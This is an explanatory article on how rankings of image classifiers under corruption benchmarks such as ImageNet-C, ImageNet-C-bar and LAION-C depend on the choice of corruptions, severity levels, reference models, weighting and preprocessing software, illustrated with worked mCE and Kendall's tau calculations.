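# How robustness rankings depend on the choice of corruptions, severity levels and software

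## How a corruption test turns error rates into a ranking

An image classifier is a program that assigns a label, such as "toucan" or "pelican", to a picture. Researchers usually judge classifiers by their clean accuracy, the share of unmodified test images that they label correctly. Real photos can be shaky, out of focus or foggy, so a model with high clean accuracy may still do badly in use. A corruption test tries to measure this by artificially degrading the test images and counting the model's mistakes. Each kind of degradation, such as noise, blur, fog or heavy compression, is called a corruption. The tester then combines each model's counts into one number and sorts the models by that number to get a robustness ranking.

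"Robustness" can also mean resistance to deliberate attack, and that calls for a different test. An attacker looks for an adversarial example: an image within a small distance of the original, on some chosen measure of distance, that the classifier gets wrong. The chapter on attacks in *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as a local worst-case problem, because what counts is the most damaging point in the neighbourhood of each image. The attacker fits the damage to one particular model. A corruption takes no account of the model: the same fog covers the picture whichever network will look at it, and the score is an average. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, set the two quantities side by side, in roughly this form:

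```
corruption robustness  = average over corruptions c of   P( f(c(x)) = y )
adversarial robustness = minimum over small changes d of P( f(x + d) = y )
```

Here f is the classifier, x an image, y its correct label, and P the probability over test images. The average in the first line weights each corruption by its frequency in the real world. Nobody knows how often fog or bit errors will appear in the images a model will be given, so a tester has to substitute a list of corruptions and a set of weights for those frequencies. Another tester may well pick a different list.

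### ImageNet-C

The list that most later tests copy or adapt is ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich introduced in the same paper. They started from the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 categories, and applied 15 corruptions in four groups:

- noise: Gaussian noise (as in low light), shot noise (from the discrete nature of light) and impulse noise (a colour version of salt-and-pepper specks)
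- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom
- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness
- digital: contrast, elastic distortion (which stretches or contracts small regions), pixelation and JPEG compression

Each corruption has five severity levels, which set its parameters. In YAMLE, a software library with an adapted copy of the corruption code, levels 1 to 5 of Gaussian noise on large images are standard deviations of 0.08, 0.12, 0.18, 0.26 and 0.38, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. Fifteen corruptions at five levels make 75 corrupted copies of the validation set, or 3.75 million images.

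Hendrycks and Dietterich wanted a fixed benchmark partly to prevent "moving goal posts and result cherry picking". They discouraged training on the 15 corruptions and asked anyone who did to say so. For tuning, they supplied four extra corruptions: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation. The benchmark is still widely used, and *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (2026), a survey of methods that adjust a model while it runs, describes it as the larger-scale test in its field. A fixed list stops researchers from picking the corruptions that make their model look best, but another reasonable list might rank the models differently.

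### From errors to scores

Write E(f,c,s) for the error rate of model f on corruption c at severity level s. The corruption error (CE) and the mean corruption error (mCE) are then:

```
CE(f,c) = [E(f,c,1) + ... + E(f,c,5)] / [E(ref,c,1) + ... + E(ref,c,5)]
mCE(f)  = average of CE(f,c) over the 15 corruptions
```

"Ref" is the reference model, which in ImageNet-C is AlexNet, a neural network from 2012. Papers usually multiply the score by 100, so AlexNet scores 100. Lower scores are better.

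Dividing by a reference model's error adjusts for how difficult each corruption is. Fog, for example, tends to hide an object more than a change of brightness does. AlexNet's error, averaged over the five severity levels, runs from 56.5% on brightness to 92.3% on impulse noise. After division by these figures, one extra percentage point of error adds about 1.8 points of CE on brightness and 1.1 on impulse noise. Hendrycks and Dietterich wrote that "any baseline will do", and later tests have used others. *From Code to Field* (2025), a test on photographs of diseased mango leaves, divides by the errors of ResNet-101. However, changing the reference model can reverse the order of two other models.

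An invented example shows the arithmetic. Two models, A and B, face one corruption, and the cells give error rates in percent.

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Sum | CE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 20 | 30 | 50 | 70 | 80 | 250 | 100 |
| Model A | 10 | 20 | 40 | 65 | 75 | 210 | 84 |
| Model B | 18 | 27 | 42 | 56 | 62 | 205 | 82 |

B wins narrowly, even though A makes only half the reference model's errors at level 1 and two thirds at level 2, where B is hardly better than the reference. If the tester divided at each level and then averaged the five ratios, A would win with a score of 77 against B's 84. CE instead sums the errors before dividing, which makes it a weighted average of the five ratios, with each level weighted by its share of the reference model's total error. In the table, level 1 has a weight of 8% and level 5 has 32%, so the severe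 levels largely decide the score.

Adding a second corruption, on which A has a CE of 70 and B a CE of 78, gives an mCE of 77 for A and 80 for B, so A leads again.

Hendrycks and Dietterich also defined a relative version, which measures how much a model loses when the images get worse:

```
relative CE(f,c) = sum over s of [E(f,c,s)   - E(f,clean)]
                   ---------------------------------------
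                   sum over s of [E(ref,c,s) - E(ref,clean)]
```

The relative mCE is the average of these values over the 15 corruptions. Suppose the clean error is 15% for the reference model, 8% for A and 14% for B. On the corruption in the table, A's relative CE is (210 − 40)/(250 − 75), or 97%, and B's is (205 − 70)/175, or 77%. A loses nearly as much accuracy as the reference model, and B loses much less.

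The paper's formula leaves it slightly unclear whether to subtract the clean error once or at every severity level, but the published results show that it is subtracted at every level. The network ResNet-50 has a CE of 80 on Gaussian noise, where AlexNet's mean error is 88.6%, so ResNet-50's mean error is about 70.9%. Subtracting ResNet-50's clean error of 23.9% leaves 47.0 points. The same calculation for AlexNet gives 88.6 − 43.5 = 45.1 points. The ratio, as a percentage, is 104, which matches the paper's results. Subtracting the clean error only once from the sum over all levels would give 83.

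The relative score can vary widely when a corruption adds little to the reference model's error. JPEG compression raises AlexNet's error rate by only 17.2 percentage points, and on that corruption the small network SqueezeNet has a CE of 134 and a relative CE of 229.

The two summaries rank the paper's seven main networks differently. By mCE, ResNet-50 comes first with 76.7 and AlexNet sixth with 100. By relative mCE, AlexNet comes first and ResNet-50 third, with 105.0. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that the gains from AlexNet to ResNet came mostly from better clean accuracy and that robustness itself had barely changed. That follows if robustness means losing little accuracy under corruption, but it is less obvious if robustness means making the fewest mistakes on foggy images, for example. AlexNet also has less accuracy to lose, because it already mislabels 43.5% of clean images. Neither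 average identifies the corruption a model handles worst, so *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* (2026), which applies both formulas to a different kind of data, reports the worst case separately.

### One photograph through the whole test

The formulas start from error rates, which are produced by a chain of operations. Here is the chain for a single ImageNet photograph, stored as a JPEG file, with the choices a tester makes along the way.

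1. Decode. Software turns the file into a grid of red, green and blue values. It has to undo the compression and convert from a format that keeps brightness apart from colour. *SysNoise* (2023), a benchmark of mismatches between training and deployment software, counts both operations among the places where implementations differ. The tester chooses the decoder, often without noticing.

2. Resize. The usual target is 256 pixels. The software has to estimate colour values at positions where the original has no pixel, and there are several ways to do it. *Real World Robustness from Systematic Noise* (2021) supplies ImageNet in versions from three decoders and six resizing methods.

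3. Crop. The tester usually keeps the central 224 × 224 pixels, the routine in *A Mixed Diet Makes DINO An Omnivorous Vision Encoder* (2026). Larger inputs are also common: *DINOv3* (2025), the report on an image model of that name, compares models at 448 or 512 pixels a side.

4. Corrupt. The tester picks the corruption, the severity level and the code. In YAMLE's code the angle of motion blur is a random draw between −45 and 45 degrees, and frost comes from a randomly chosen photograph of ice, so the random seed is a choice as well. So is the place of this step in the sequence. TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, offers its own rebuild of ImageNet-C, and the notes to one version read "Fix crop/resize ordering, file encoding".

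5. Save and reload, or skip this step. Hendrycks and Dietterich released their images as lightly compressed JPEG files, which means that a picture with Gaussian noise also carries a little compression damage. In an in-memory evaluation, the software corrupts the image just before it enters the model and never saves it.

6. Normalise. The software subtracts a fixed mean from each colour channel and divides by a fixed standard deviation. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026) uses means of 0.485, 0.456 and 0.406 and deviations of 0.229, 0.224 and 0.225. The tester has little freedom here, because the constants have to match the ones from the model's training.

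7. Classify. The model gives each category a score, and the tester checks whether the top category matches the label. Some models have no classification layer of their own. The DINOv3 team trained a linear layer on top of each frozen model, so their results describe the model and that layer together.

8. Average. The tester decides how many images to use, which corruptions, which severity levels (the severity grid), which reference model and which formula.

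Papers differ widely in how they do the last step. *Probing Transformer Representations* tests five corruptions at levels 1, 3 and 5 on the small images of the CIFAR-10 dataset. *Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) uses only level 5. *SwordBench* (2026) omits level 5 on the grounds that the damage often hides the object completely. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026), a test of models that handle both images and text, computes mCE over 49 corruptions, 42 at three levels and seven without levels.

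### Comparing two rankings

A ranking inversion occurs when two tests rank a pair of models in opposite orders. For example, in Hendrycks and Dietterich's results, ResNet-50 has a lower clean error than DenseNet-121 (23.9% against 25.6%) but a higher mCE (76.7 against 73.4).

Kendall's tau sums up the agreement between two whole rankings. Count the pairs of models that keep their order, subtract the inverted pairs, and divide by the number of all pairs:

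```
tau = (pairs in the same order - inverted pairs) / all pairs
```

Tau is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for exactly opposite rankings, and 0 when as many pairs disagree as agree. The share of inverted pairs is (1 − tau)/2. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao, 2026) uses the same measure to check whether a small part of a language-model benchmark ranks models as the whole benchmark does.

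Four models from the DINOv3 report make a convenient example.

| Model | Clean accuracy (%) | Rank | mCE | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEcore | 89.3 | 1 | 22.7 | 2 |
| SigLIP 2 | 89.1 | 2 | 30.0 | 4 |
| DINOv3 | 88.4 | 3 | 19.6 | 1 |
| DINOv2 | 87.3 | 4 | 24.1 | 3 |

Four models form six pairs. PEcore stays ahead of SigLIP 2 and DINOv2, and DINOv3 stays ahead of DINOv2. The other three pairs reverse, with DINOv3 overtaking PEcore and SigLIP 2, and DINOv2 overtaking SigLIP 2. Tau is therefore (3 − 3)/6 = 0. For the seven networks of 2019, mCE and relative mCE order 9 of the 21 pairs differently, which gives a tau of 0.14.

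Tau needs careful interpretation with lists this short, because one inverted pair among four models lowers it by a third. It also gives a swap between near-equal models the same weight as a swap between models far apart, and PEcore leads SigLIP 2 by only 0.2 points in clean accuracy.

Any of the eight steps can change a score without changing the ranking. If a new decoder adds one point to every model's mCE, the new scores aren't comparable with the old ones, but the order is the same and tau stays at 1. The order changes only when a choice affects the models unequally, and by more than the gap between them. PEcore and DINOv2 are 1.4 points of mCE apart, so a choice that raises PEcore's mCE by 1.5 points more than DINOv2's swaps them. DINOv3 and SigLIP 2 are 10.4 points apart, so it would take a much larger difference to swap them.

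Corruptions can affect models unequally enough to reverse their order. In *uTHCD-C* (2026), a corruption test on handwritten Tamil characters, the network GoogLeNet classifies 90.0% of characters correctly under Gaussian noise and EfficientNet 71.5%. With altered contrast, EfficientNet classifies 96.8% correctly and GoogLeNet 76.8%. The problem also extends beyond images. In *The Benchmark Lottery*, Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021) found on several machine-learning benchmarks that choosing different tasks could significantly alter the relative standing of methods. Anyone reading a robustness ranking needs to know whether each choice, from the decoder to the final average, shifts all the models' scores alike or changes their order.

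## Replacing the list of corruptions: ImageNet-C and ImageNet-C-bar

Replacing the list of corruptions while keeping the same photographs, models and averaging shows whether the list affects the ranking. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) did this with ImageNet-C in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*. They put together ten new corruptions, called ImageNet-C-bar (written with a bar over the C), that look different from the original 15 but cause an ordinary ResNet-50 to make about as many errors. They then compared eight versions of ResNet-50 on both lists.

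They suspected that some of the progress on ImageNet-C came from training images that happened to look like the test.

### Training on altered images

Data augmentation means altering the training photographs at random, for example by shifting, rotating or recolouring them, while keeping their labels. Training on these more varied images teaches the network to ignore the alterations. By 2021, several methods with large gains on ImageNet-C relied on data augmentation.

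Training on foggy pictures is an obvious loophole, because the model will then do well on fog. The early version of ImageNet-C, in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018), was meant to test models on novel corruptions. Researchers therefore removed any transform from their augmentations that also appeared in the test.

Mintun and colleagues showed in a small experiment that this may not be enough. They trained several networks on CIFAR-10, each with one kind of transform and none with motion blur, and then tested them on motion blur. The networks trained on shifted, sheared or rotated pictures still did much better than the baseline, but those trained on colour changes didn't improve on it. The training software overlaid several altered copies of each picture, and a few overlaid shifted copies look much like a blur.

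### A distance between transforms

To test the suspicion more widely, they needed a measure of how alike two transforms are. They took a network trained with default augmentation only and used its last hidden layer, the list of numbers from which the network picks a label. For each transform they calculated how far these numbers move, averaged over a sample of images:

```
f(t) = average over images x of [ h(t(x)) - h(x) ]
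```

Here h(x) is the last hidden layer for image x, and t is the transform. Each transform is a point in a feature space, where transforms that affect the network similarly are close together, even if their code has nothing in common.

An augmentation scheme has many such points, because it draws a different transform for each picture. The distance between their centre and the centre of the corruption predicts errors badly. In one trial, Mintun and colleagues trained networks on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur and tested them on impulse noise. As they lowered the share of impulse noise, the distance between the centres grew steadily, but the error stayed low until the share was almost zero, probably because networks can learn from rare examples.

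They therefore used the closest point in the cloud, which they called the minimal sample distance (MSD):

```
MSD(A, c) = min over a in A of || f(a) - average of f(c) ||
```

A is a large sample of transforms from the augmentation scheme (100,000 in the paper's experiments), and the average is over random draws of the corruption c. The MSD is small if the scheme even occasionally produces a transform close to the corruption.

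In their main test, Mintun and colleagues trained a network with each of the 512 augmentation schemes that can be made by including or leaving out each of nine basic transforms. The rank correlation between MSD and error was above 0.6 for 12 of the 15 corruptions in CIFAR-10-C, the CIFAR-10 counterpart of ImageNet-C (1 would mean the two orderings agree completely). The correlations, listed in an appendix, run from 0.90 for impulse noise and 0.86 for motion blur down to 0.35 for pixelation, 0.33 for JPEG compression and 0.27 for brightness. MSD therefore works well for noise and blur, but hardly at all for changes in brightness.

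In another experiment in the appendix, networks were trained with AugMix, a method that chains and overlays common image transforms and normally produces millions of alterations during training. Using only about 1,000 randomly chosen alterations gave the same error on CIFAR-10-C. Training on only the alterations closest to the test corruptions lowered the error by about one percentage point, while training on only the most distant ones raised it by about five points.

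### Choosing ten dissimilar corruptions

If the gains come from resemblance to ImageNet-C, they should shrink on corruptions that don't resemble it. Mintun and colleagues adapted 30 new corruptions from image filters and noise patterns available online, each at ten strengths. From these they built 100,000 candidate lists of ten corruptions at five severity levels. They kept only the lists on which the baseline model's average error was within 1% of its error on ImageNet-C. Without that rule, the search for dissimilar corruptions would probably have picked the most severe distortions, because heavily damaged images tend to lie far from everything else.

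For each candidate list they took every new corruption, found the distance to its nearest neighbour in ImageNet-C, and averaged these distances. The ten corruptions that contributed most to the distance, over repeated runs of the procedure, became ImageNet-C-bar:

- random patterns: blue noise, brown noise, Perlin noise and plasma noise
- regular waves: single-frequency noise and concentric sine waves
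- the rest: checkerboard, sparkles, inverse sparkles and caustic refraction

The procedure used only a network trained with default augmentation, and it was fixed before the augmentation methods' scores were examined. The corruptions therefore could not have been deliberately picked because the methods fail on them.

### Eight versions of ResNet-50

All eight entries have the same architecture and differ in training. Patch Gaussian adds noise to square patches of images. AutoAugment uses combinations of transforms that an algorithm selected for clean accuracy. Stylized-ImageNet mixes in photographs repainted in other artistic styles. ANT uses noise from an adversary trained to make it harmful, and DeepAugment alters images with another neural network. The table gives the average error in percent, not divided by a reference model's error. The ± figures are standard deviations across training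 runs. ANT and the two DeepAugment entries are single downloaded models with somewhat different training settings.

| Training method | ImageNet-C | Rank | ImageNet-C-bar | Rank | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepAugment + AugMix | 41.0 | 1 | 48.3 | 1 | +7.3 |
| DeepAugment | 46.6 | 2 | 51.0 | 2 | +4.4 |
| ANT | 48.8 | 3 | 53.9 | 4 | +5.1 |
| AugMix | 49.2 ± 0.7 | 4 | 52.4 ± 0.2 | 3 | +3.2 |
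| Patch Gaussian | 49.3 ± 0.2 | 5 | 56.6 ± 0.4 | 7 | +7.3 |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 52.4 ± 0.1 | 6 | 55.8 ± 0.3 | 6 | +3.4 |
| AutoAugment | 55.0 ± 0.2 | 7 | 55.7 ± 0.3 | 5 | +0.7 |
| Baseline | 58.1 ± 0.4 | 8 | 57.7 ± 0.2 | 8 | −0.4 |

Every augmentation method does worse on ImageNet-C-bar than on ImageNet-C, while the baseline does not. The drops vary widely. Patch Gaussian and AugMix are nearly tied on ImageNet-C but 4.2 points apart on ImageNet-C-bar, and Patch Gaussian's lead over the baseline shrinks from 8.8 points to 1.1.

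Four of the 28 pairs change order, which gives a Kendall's tau of (24 − 4)/28, or about 0.71. Two of these inversions are too small to mean much. ANT leads AugMix by 0.4 points on ImageNet-C, less than the spread of 0.7 between AugMix's runs, and AutoAugment leads Stylized-ImageNet by 0.1 points on ImageNet-C-bar, where each varies by 0.3. The other two inversions are more reliable, and both involve Patch Gaussian. It leads Stylized-ImageNet by 3.1 points and AutoAugment by 5.7 on ImageNet-C, but trails them by 0.8 and 0.9 on ImageNet-C-bar.

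The CIFAR-10 results support the second of these. Patch Gaussian has a lower error than AutoAugment on CIFAR-10-C (17.0% against 19.4%) but a higher error on the new list (23.8% against 21.0%). Every spread in that comparison is at most 0.5 points.

Mintun and colleagues also checked how much their result depended on their own list of corruptions. Without blue noise and checkerboard, AutoAugment has an error of 57.3% and Patch Gaussian 57.2%, about the same as the 57.4% of the baseline, a network with no special training. AugMix keeps a lead of about three points. The errors on individual corruptions can be used to re-rank all eight entries on the remaining eight corruptions. In this ranking, Stylized-ImageNet and Patch Gaussian both move back ahead of AutoAugment, two inversions remain, and tau rises to 0.86. Half of the inversions thus depended on two of the ten corruptions, although AutoAugment,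 Patch Gaussian and the baseline are then too close to rank with any confidence.

### Is the new list simply harder?

The baseline's error hardly changes, but ImageNet-C-bar was designed to keep it about the same. Better evidence comes from five models that, according to Mintun and colleagues, don't rely mainly on augmentation.

| Model | ImageNet-C error (%) | ImageNet-C-bar error (%) |
|---|---|---|
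| ResNeXt with weakly supervised pretraining | 38.1 | 39.2 |
| ResNeSt-50 | 44.4 | 41.6 |
| ViT-S, a small vision transformer | 44.5 | 41.1 |
| Noisy Student | 52.1 | 52.2 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 55.7 | 53.4 |

Three of them improve, one is unchanged and one gets slightly worse, so the new list isn't harder in general. The contrast with the augmentation methods is imperfect, because Noisy Student also uses augmentation, along with a new training procedure.

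Comparing models across the two tables adds nine ranking changes among the 40 pairs with one model from each table. In all nine, the augmented ResNet-50 has the lower error on ImageNet-C and the higher error on ImageNet-C-bar. For example, EfficientNet-B0's error is 6.4 points higher than Patch Gaussian's on ImageNet-C but 3.2 points lower on ImageNet-C-bar.

### How far resemblance explains the losses

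Patch Gaussian fits the explanation best. Its MSD is small for the noise corruptions and for glass blur, which shuffles neighbouring pixels and so acts rather like noise. ImageNet-C contains three kinds of noise as well as glass blur, and Patch Gaussian helps little with sparkles or sine waves. AutoAugment, which loses least, contains a broad mixture of transforms.

Selection is another possible explanation. Researchers develop and publish methods partly because they score well on ImageNet-C, and a method picked for its score on one list of corruptions will tend to lose some of its lead on any other, whatever its training images look like. AutoAugment fits this explanation too, since its designers optimised clean accuracy. But selection can't explain the experiment with 512 schemes. Nobody had picked those schemes for their scores, yet resemblance between training images and corruptions was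 still associated with lower error on most corruptions. Both effects probably contribute to the ImageNet results.

Stylized-ImageNet loses 3.4 points even though its repainted photographs don't look like any of the corruptions. Mintun and colleagues suggest that the repainting mostly changes texture and so helps mainly against fine-grained corruptions, which are rarer in the new list. Its results on individual corruptions are consistent with that. It beats the baseline by 9.8 points on single-frequency noise and by 5.1 on concentric sine waves, but does 4.6 points worse on sparkles. Still, they offered this explanation after seeing the results, and the MSD would not have predicted the loss. Stylising images can also reduce accuracy on clean images, as in *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness* (2025), where a related method called StyleAug lowers it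 from 69.5% to 54.4% on ImageNet.

Blue noise is a different kind of exception. It is far from ImageNet-C in the feature space but conceptually close to impulse noise, and every augmentation method improved performance on it, by 8 to 34 points. Mintun and colleagues say their measure may have failed here, perhaps because impulse noise adds bright pixels and blue noise dark ones. If so, ImageNet-C-bar contains at least one corruption that isn't really new, and the losses would have been larger with a stricter list.

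AugMix and DeepAugment still beat the baseline on ImageNet-C-bar, by 5.3 and 6.7 points, and a broad augmentation scheme is more likely to produce images similar to those from a corruption that nobody has thought of yet.

### Holding corruptions out

Mintun and colleagues compared corruption robustness to an ordinary learning problem in which the augmentations are the training set and the corruptions are the test set. In ImageNet-C, that test set has only 15 members. With so little data, the normal practice is to tune on a validation set and leave a separate test set untouched until the end. They proposed doing the same with corruptions, using groups that are dissimilar from each other. They argued that the four extra corruptions Hendrycks and Dietterich supplied for tuning don't serve this purpose because they are too similar to the other 15.

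Later researchers have followed the proposal only in part. *BIRD* (2025), a method for passing robustness from one network to another, trains its teacher networks on the 15 standard corruptions and tests the students on the same four extras. Because the teachers trained on Gaussian noise and defocus blur, success on two similar extras, speckle noise and Gaussian blur, is weak evidence of general robustness. *Uniformity First* (2025), on adapting vision-language models to corrupted images, follows the proposal more closely. It tunes its settings on four ImageNet-C corruptions and then uses ImageNet-C-bar as a second test, but only at the highest severity level.

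A held-out list also stops being held out once it is public, as later results on ImageNet-C-bar suggest. Gavrikov and Keuper (2024), in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, tested 48 ResNet-50 models on both lists, with the same software and the same machines throughout. Their ImageNet-C figure is the average accuracy over all 19 corruptions, including the four extras. These are the five best models on ImageNet-C:

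| Model | ImageNet-C accuracy (%) | Rank of 48 | ImageNet-C-bar accuracy (%) | Rank of 48 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepAugment + AugMix | 59.5 | 1 | 51.3 | 3 |
| PRIME | 55.3 | 2 | 49.0 | 12 |
| DeepAugment | 54.4 | 3 | 48.4 | 14 |
| NoisyMix | 54.2 | 4 | 50.6 | 5 |
| PixMix (180 epochs) | 53.0 | 5 | 59.5 | 1 |

Among the study's 12 models that differ by augmentation, 12 of the 66 pairs change order, which gives a tau of 0.64. Eight of those pairs include one of the two PixMix models. *PixMix* (Hendrycks, Zou and colleagues, 2021) blends training photographs with 14,230 fractals and 4,700 feature visualisations, which are synthetic images that strongly activate particular neurons. These intricate patterns probably look more like plasma noise or concentric waves than like fog or blur. If so, the resemblance effect is again favouring a method, this time on the new list. PixMix came out after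 ImageNet-C-bar, and its developers tested on it. *Fourier-basis Functions to Bridge Augmentation Gap* (2024) goes further in that direction. It adds wave patterns to the training images and tests on a list that includes single-frequency noise.

PRIME fell from second place to twelfth. It builds its training images from random filters, smooth warps and random colour changes. *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers* (2022), a thesis that analyses the method, presents the similarity between PRIME's augmented images and the corrupted test images as a measure of "fitness" for the benchmark. This similarity is reasonable to want if the benchmark represents the conditions in which the model will be used, but Mintun and colleagues regard it as a reason to doubt the score.

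*Suppress and Diversify* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller reversal between the two lists. The augmentation TriAug has a lower mCE on ImageNet-C (70.3) than Mixup (71.7) and AugMix (72.8), but a higher one on ImageNet-C-bar (75.5, against 71.4 for Mixup and 74.8 for AugMix). The paper's own method, which keeps the parts of a network that react least to corruption, lowers mCE on ImageNet-C in all eleven settings of the main comparison, but raises it on ImageNet-C-bar in four of them, by 0.2 to 0.6 points. These increases are small, but reporting only ImageNet-C would overstate the benefit. With AugMix, for example, the method lowers mCE by 4.7 points on ImageNet-C and raises it by 0.6 on ImageNet-C-bar.

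### Every replacement is also a choice

An obvious objection to ImageNet-C-bar is that we have no more reason to think it represents real-world corruptions than we have for ImageNet-C. In *PRIME*, Modas, Rade and colleagues (2021) call the problem ill-defined because nobody has a formal description of all possible common corruptions. Mintun and colleagues chose ten corruptions from 30 candidates, which allow about 30 million different lists. Distance from ImageNet-C narrows the choice, but a corruption isn't likely to occur just because it differs from those in an earlier test. The result also depends on the data and the network used to measure distance. The same procedure on CIFAR-10 produced a list that shared only five of its ten corruptions with the ImageNet list. The other five included lines, ripples and a circular motion blur.

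This objection limits ImageNet-C-bar as a replacement, but it doesn't affect the finding that the order changes, since two reasonable lists are enough to show that. Mintun and colleagues also suggest a less arbitrary way to choose corruptions, which is to look for those closest in feature space to the damage found in real photographs. The list would then depend on the use, so a car camera and a medical scanner would get different lists.

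Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, chose their replacement by hand and for a different reason. They argue that ImageNet-C no longer tests unfamiliar images, because models now train on huge web collections that already contain noisy, blurred and compressed pictures. Their six distortions are deliberately artificial: mosaics, digital glitches, vertical lines, geometric shapes, stickers, and a checkerboard of light and dark squares. Unlike Mintun and colleagues, they raised the difficulty until either people or a reference model did no better than chance at the top level.

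Across 40 models with at least 60% accuracy on ImageNet-C, Kendall's tau between ImageNet-C and LAION-C is 0.66, so about one in six pairs of models changes order. Not all of these changes are due to the distortions, because models choose among 16 broad categories on LAION-C, while the ImageNet-C figures in this comparison use all 1,000. Leaving out the weaker models probably also lowers tau, since the remaining scores are closer together.

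Rankings on LAION-C depend just as much on which corruptions are included. On the full list, a large BEiT-v2 model averages 47.7% accuracy and a smaller vision transformer, AugReg base, averages 47.1%. The BEiT-v2 model is much more accurate on the sticker corruption (43.8% against 17.6%) but much less accurate on geometric shapes (11.8% against 42.4%). Without the stickers, the smaller model leads by 53.0% to 48.5%.

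## Overlapping corruptions as hidden weights

Averaging all corruptions equally still gives some kinds of robustness extra weight if the corruptions overlap, meaning that robustness to one goes together with robustness to another. ImageNet-C contains Gaussian, shot and impulse noise, and a model that is robust to one of them is usually robust to the other two. A method that handles noise well therefore gets credit for it three times.

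A hypothetical test with three kinds of noise and one kind of blur shows how much overlap can matter. Model N was trained on noisy images and model B on a broader mixture. The table gives their error rates in percent.

| | Gaussian noise | Shot noise | Impulse noise | Blur | Average of the four | Average of noise and blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model N | 40 | 42 | 44 | 70 | 49 | 56 |
| Model B | 52 | 54 | 56 | 50 | 53 | 52 |

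N's error is 12 points lower than B's on noise and 20 points higher on blur, so N ranks first whenever noise has more than 62.5% of the weight. Three of the four corruptions are noise, so weighting all corruptions equally gives noise 75% of the weight, and N wins by four points. Weighting the two categories equally gives noise 50%, and B wins by four points.

The same reversal occurs in published results. *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (Rusak, Schott and colleagues, 2020) compares AugMix with ANT3x3, a version of the paper's adversarial noise training in which neighbouring pixels get related noise. ANT3x3 classifies 50.4% of ImageNet-C images correctly and AugMix 48.3%. Without the three noise corruptions, AugMix leads 50.4% to 47.0%.

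Their errors on individual corruptions make it possible to recalculate the mCE with other votes (lower is better):

| Votes | Weight of noise | ANT3x3 | AugMix |
|---|---|---|---|
| One for each of the 15 corruptions | 20% | 63.3 | 65.3 |
| The three noises share one vote, the other 12 keep theirs | 8% | 66.9 | 65.0 |
| One for each of the four official groups | 25% | 61.8 | 65.4 |

Merging the noise corruptions into one category puts AugMix first. Weighting the official groups equally instead helps ANT3x3, because noise is the smallest group and its weight goes up. The two methods tie when noise has a weight of about 14%. Equal weighting of categories is therefore not neutral, because the result depends on how the categories are drawn.

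### The overlapping score

Hendrycks and Dietterich grouped their corruptions by what they look like or where they come from. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks*, proposed measuring instead whether training against one corruption protects a network against another. For a pair of corruptions c1 and c2, they train three copies of the same network: a standard one on clean images, m1 on images of which half have corruption c1, and m2 on images of which half have c2. They then test all three copies on clean images and on both kinds of corrupted images, and calculate:

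```
R(m,c) = accuracy of m under corruption c / accuracy of m on clean images

T(c1 to c2) = [R(m1,c2) - R(std,c2)] / [R(m2,c2) - R(std,c2)]
T(c2 to c1) = [R(m2,c1) - R(std,c1)] / [R(m1,c1) - R(std,c1)]

overlapping score = max( 0, average of the two T values )
```

R is the share of its clean accuracy that a model keeps under a corruption, and "std" is the standard copy. T is the fraction of the benefit of training on the test corruption that a model gets by training on the other corruption instead. Suppose the standard copy keeps 40% of its accuracy under c2, the copy trained on c2 keeps 80%, and the copy trained on c1 keeps 70%. Then T(c1 to c2) is 30/40, or 0.75. If T in the other direction is 0.5, the score is their average, 0.625. Identical corruptions score 1, and corruptions that give no protection against each other score 0. The average can hide a one-way effect, where training on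 c1 helps against c2 but not the reverse.

Laugros and colleagues calculated the score for every pair of ImageNet-C corruptions on 100 ImageNet categories, using two architectures, ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121. This meant training thirty models over two weeks on one graphics processor. The scores were very similar for both architectures, which the researchers took as a sign that the measure doesn't depend on the architecture. However, both are convolutional networks, so the comparison leaves out vision transformers.

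The three noises overlap strongly. More generally, corruptions that damage fine texture (noise, blur, pixelation and JPEG compression) overlap with one another.

### Blur, brightness and ImageNet-C

Laugros and colleagues call a list of corruptions unbalanced if robustness to the whole list correlates more strongly with robustness to one of its corruptions than to another. A corruption that overlaps with many others on the list effectively has its own weight plus part of theirs. In ImageNet-C, the blurs gain weight this way, but brightness does not. Laugros and colleagues see no reason why resisting several kinds of blur should count for more than resisting a change in lighting.

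To check this on real models, they split ImageNet-C in two. The first set has the eight corruptions that contribute most to the total overlap (three noises, four blurs and pixelation), and the second has the other seven. The table gives the average CE for each of five ResNet-50 models, with the improvement over the standard one in brackets. It also gives the CE on two extra corruptions, border and obstruction.

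| Model | Overlapping set | Other seven | Border | Obstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 81 | 73 | 53 | 63 |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 71 (10) | 68 (5) | 56 | 69 |
| AugMix | 66 (15) | 65 (8) | 50 | 63 |
| ANT3x3 | 60 (21) | 68 (5) | 58 | 71 |
| DeepAugment | 59 (22) | 63 (10) | 60 | 72 |

All four trained models gain more on the overlapping set than on the other set, and ANT3x3 gains about four times as much. The standard model has a higher error on the overlapping set, but that doesn't account for the difference, because the gains are also larger relative to its CE: 12% to 27% on the overlapping set and 7% to 14% on the other.

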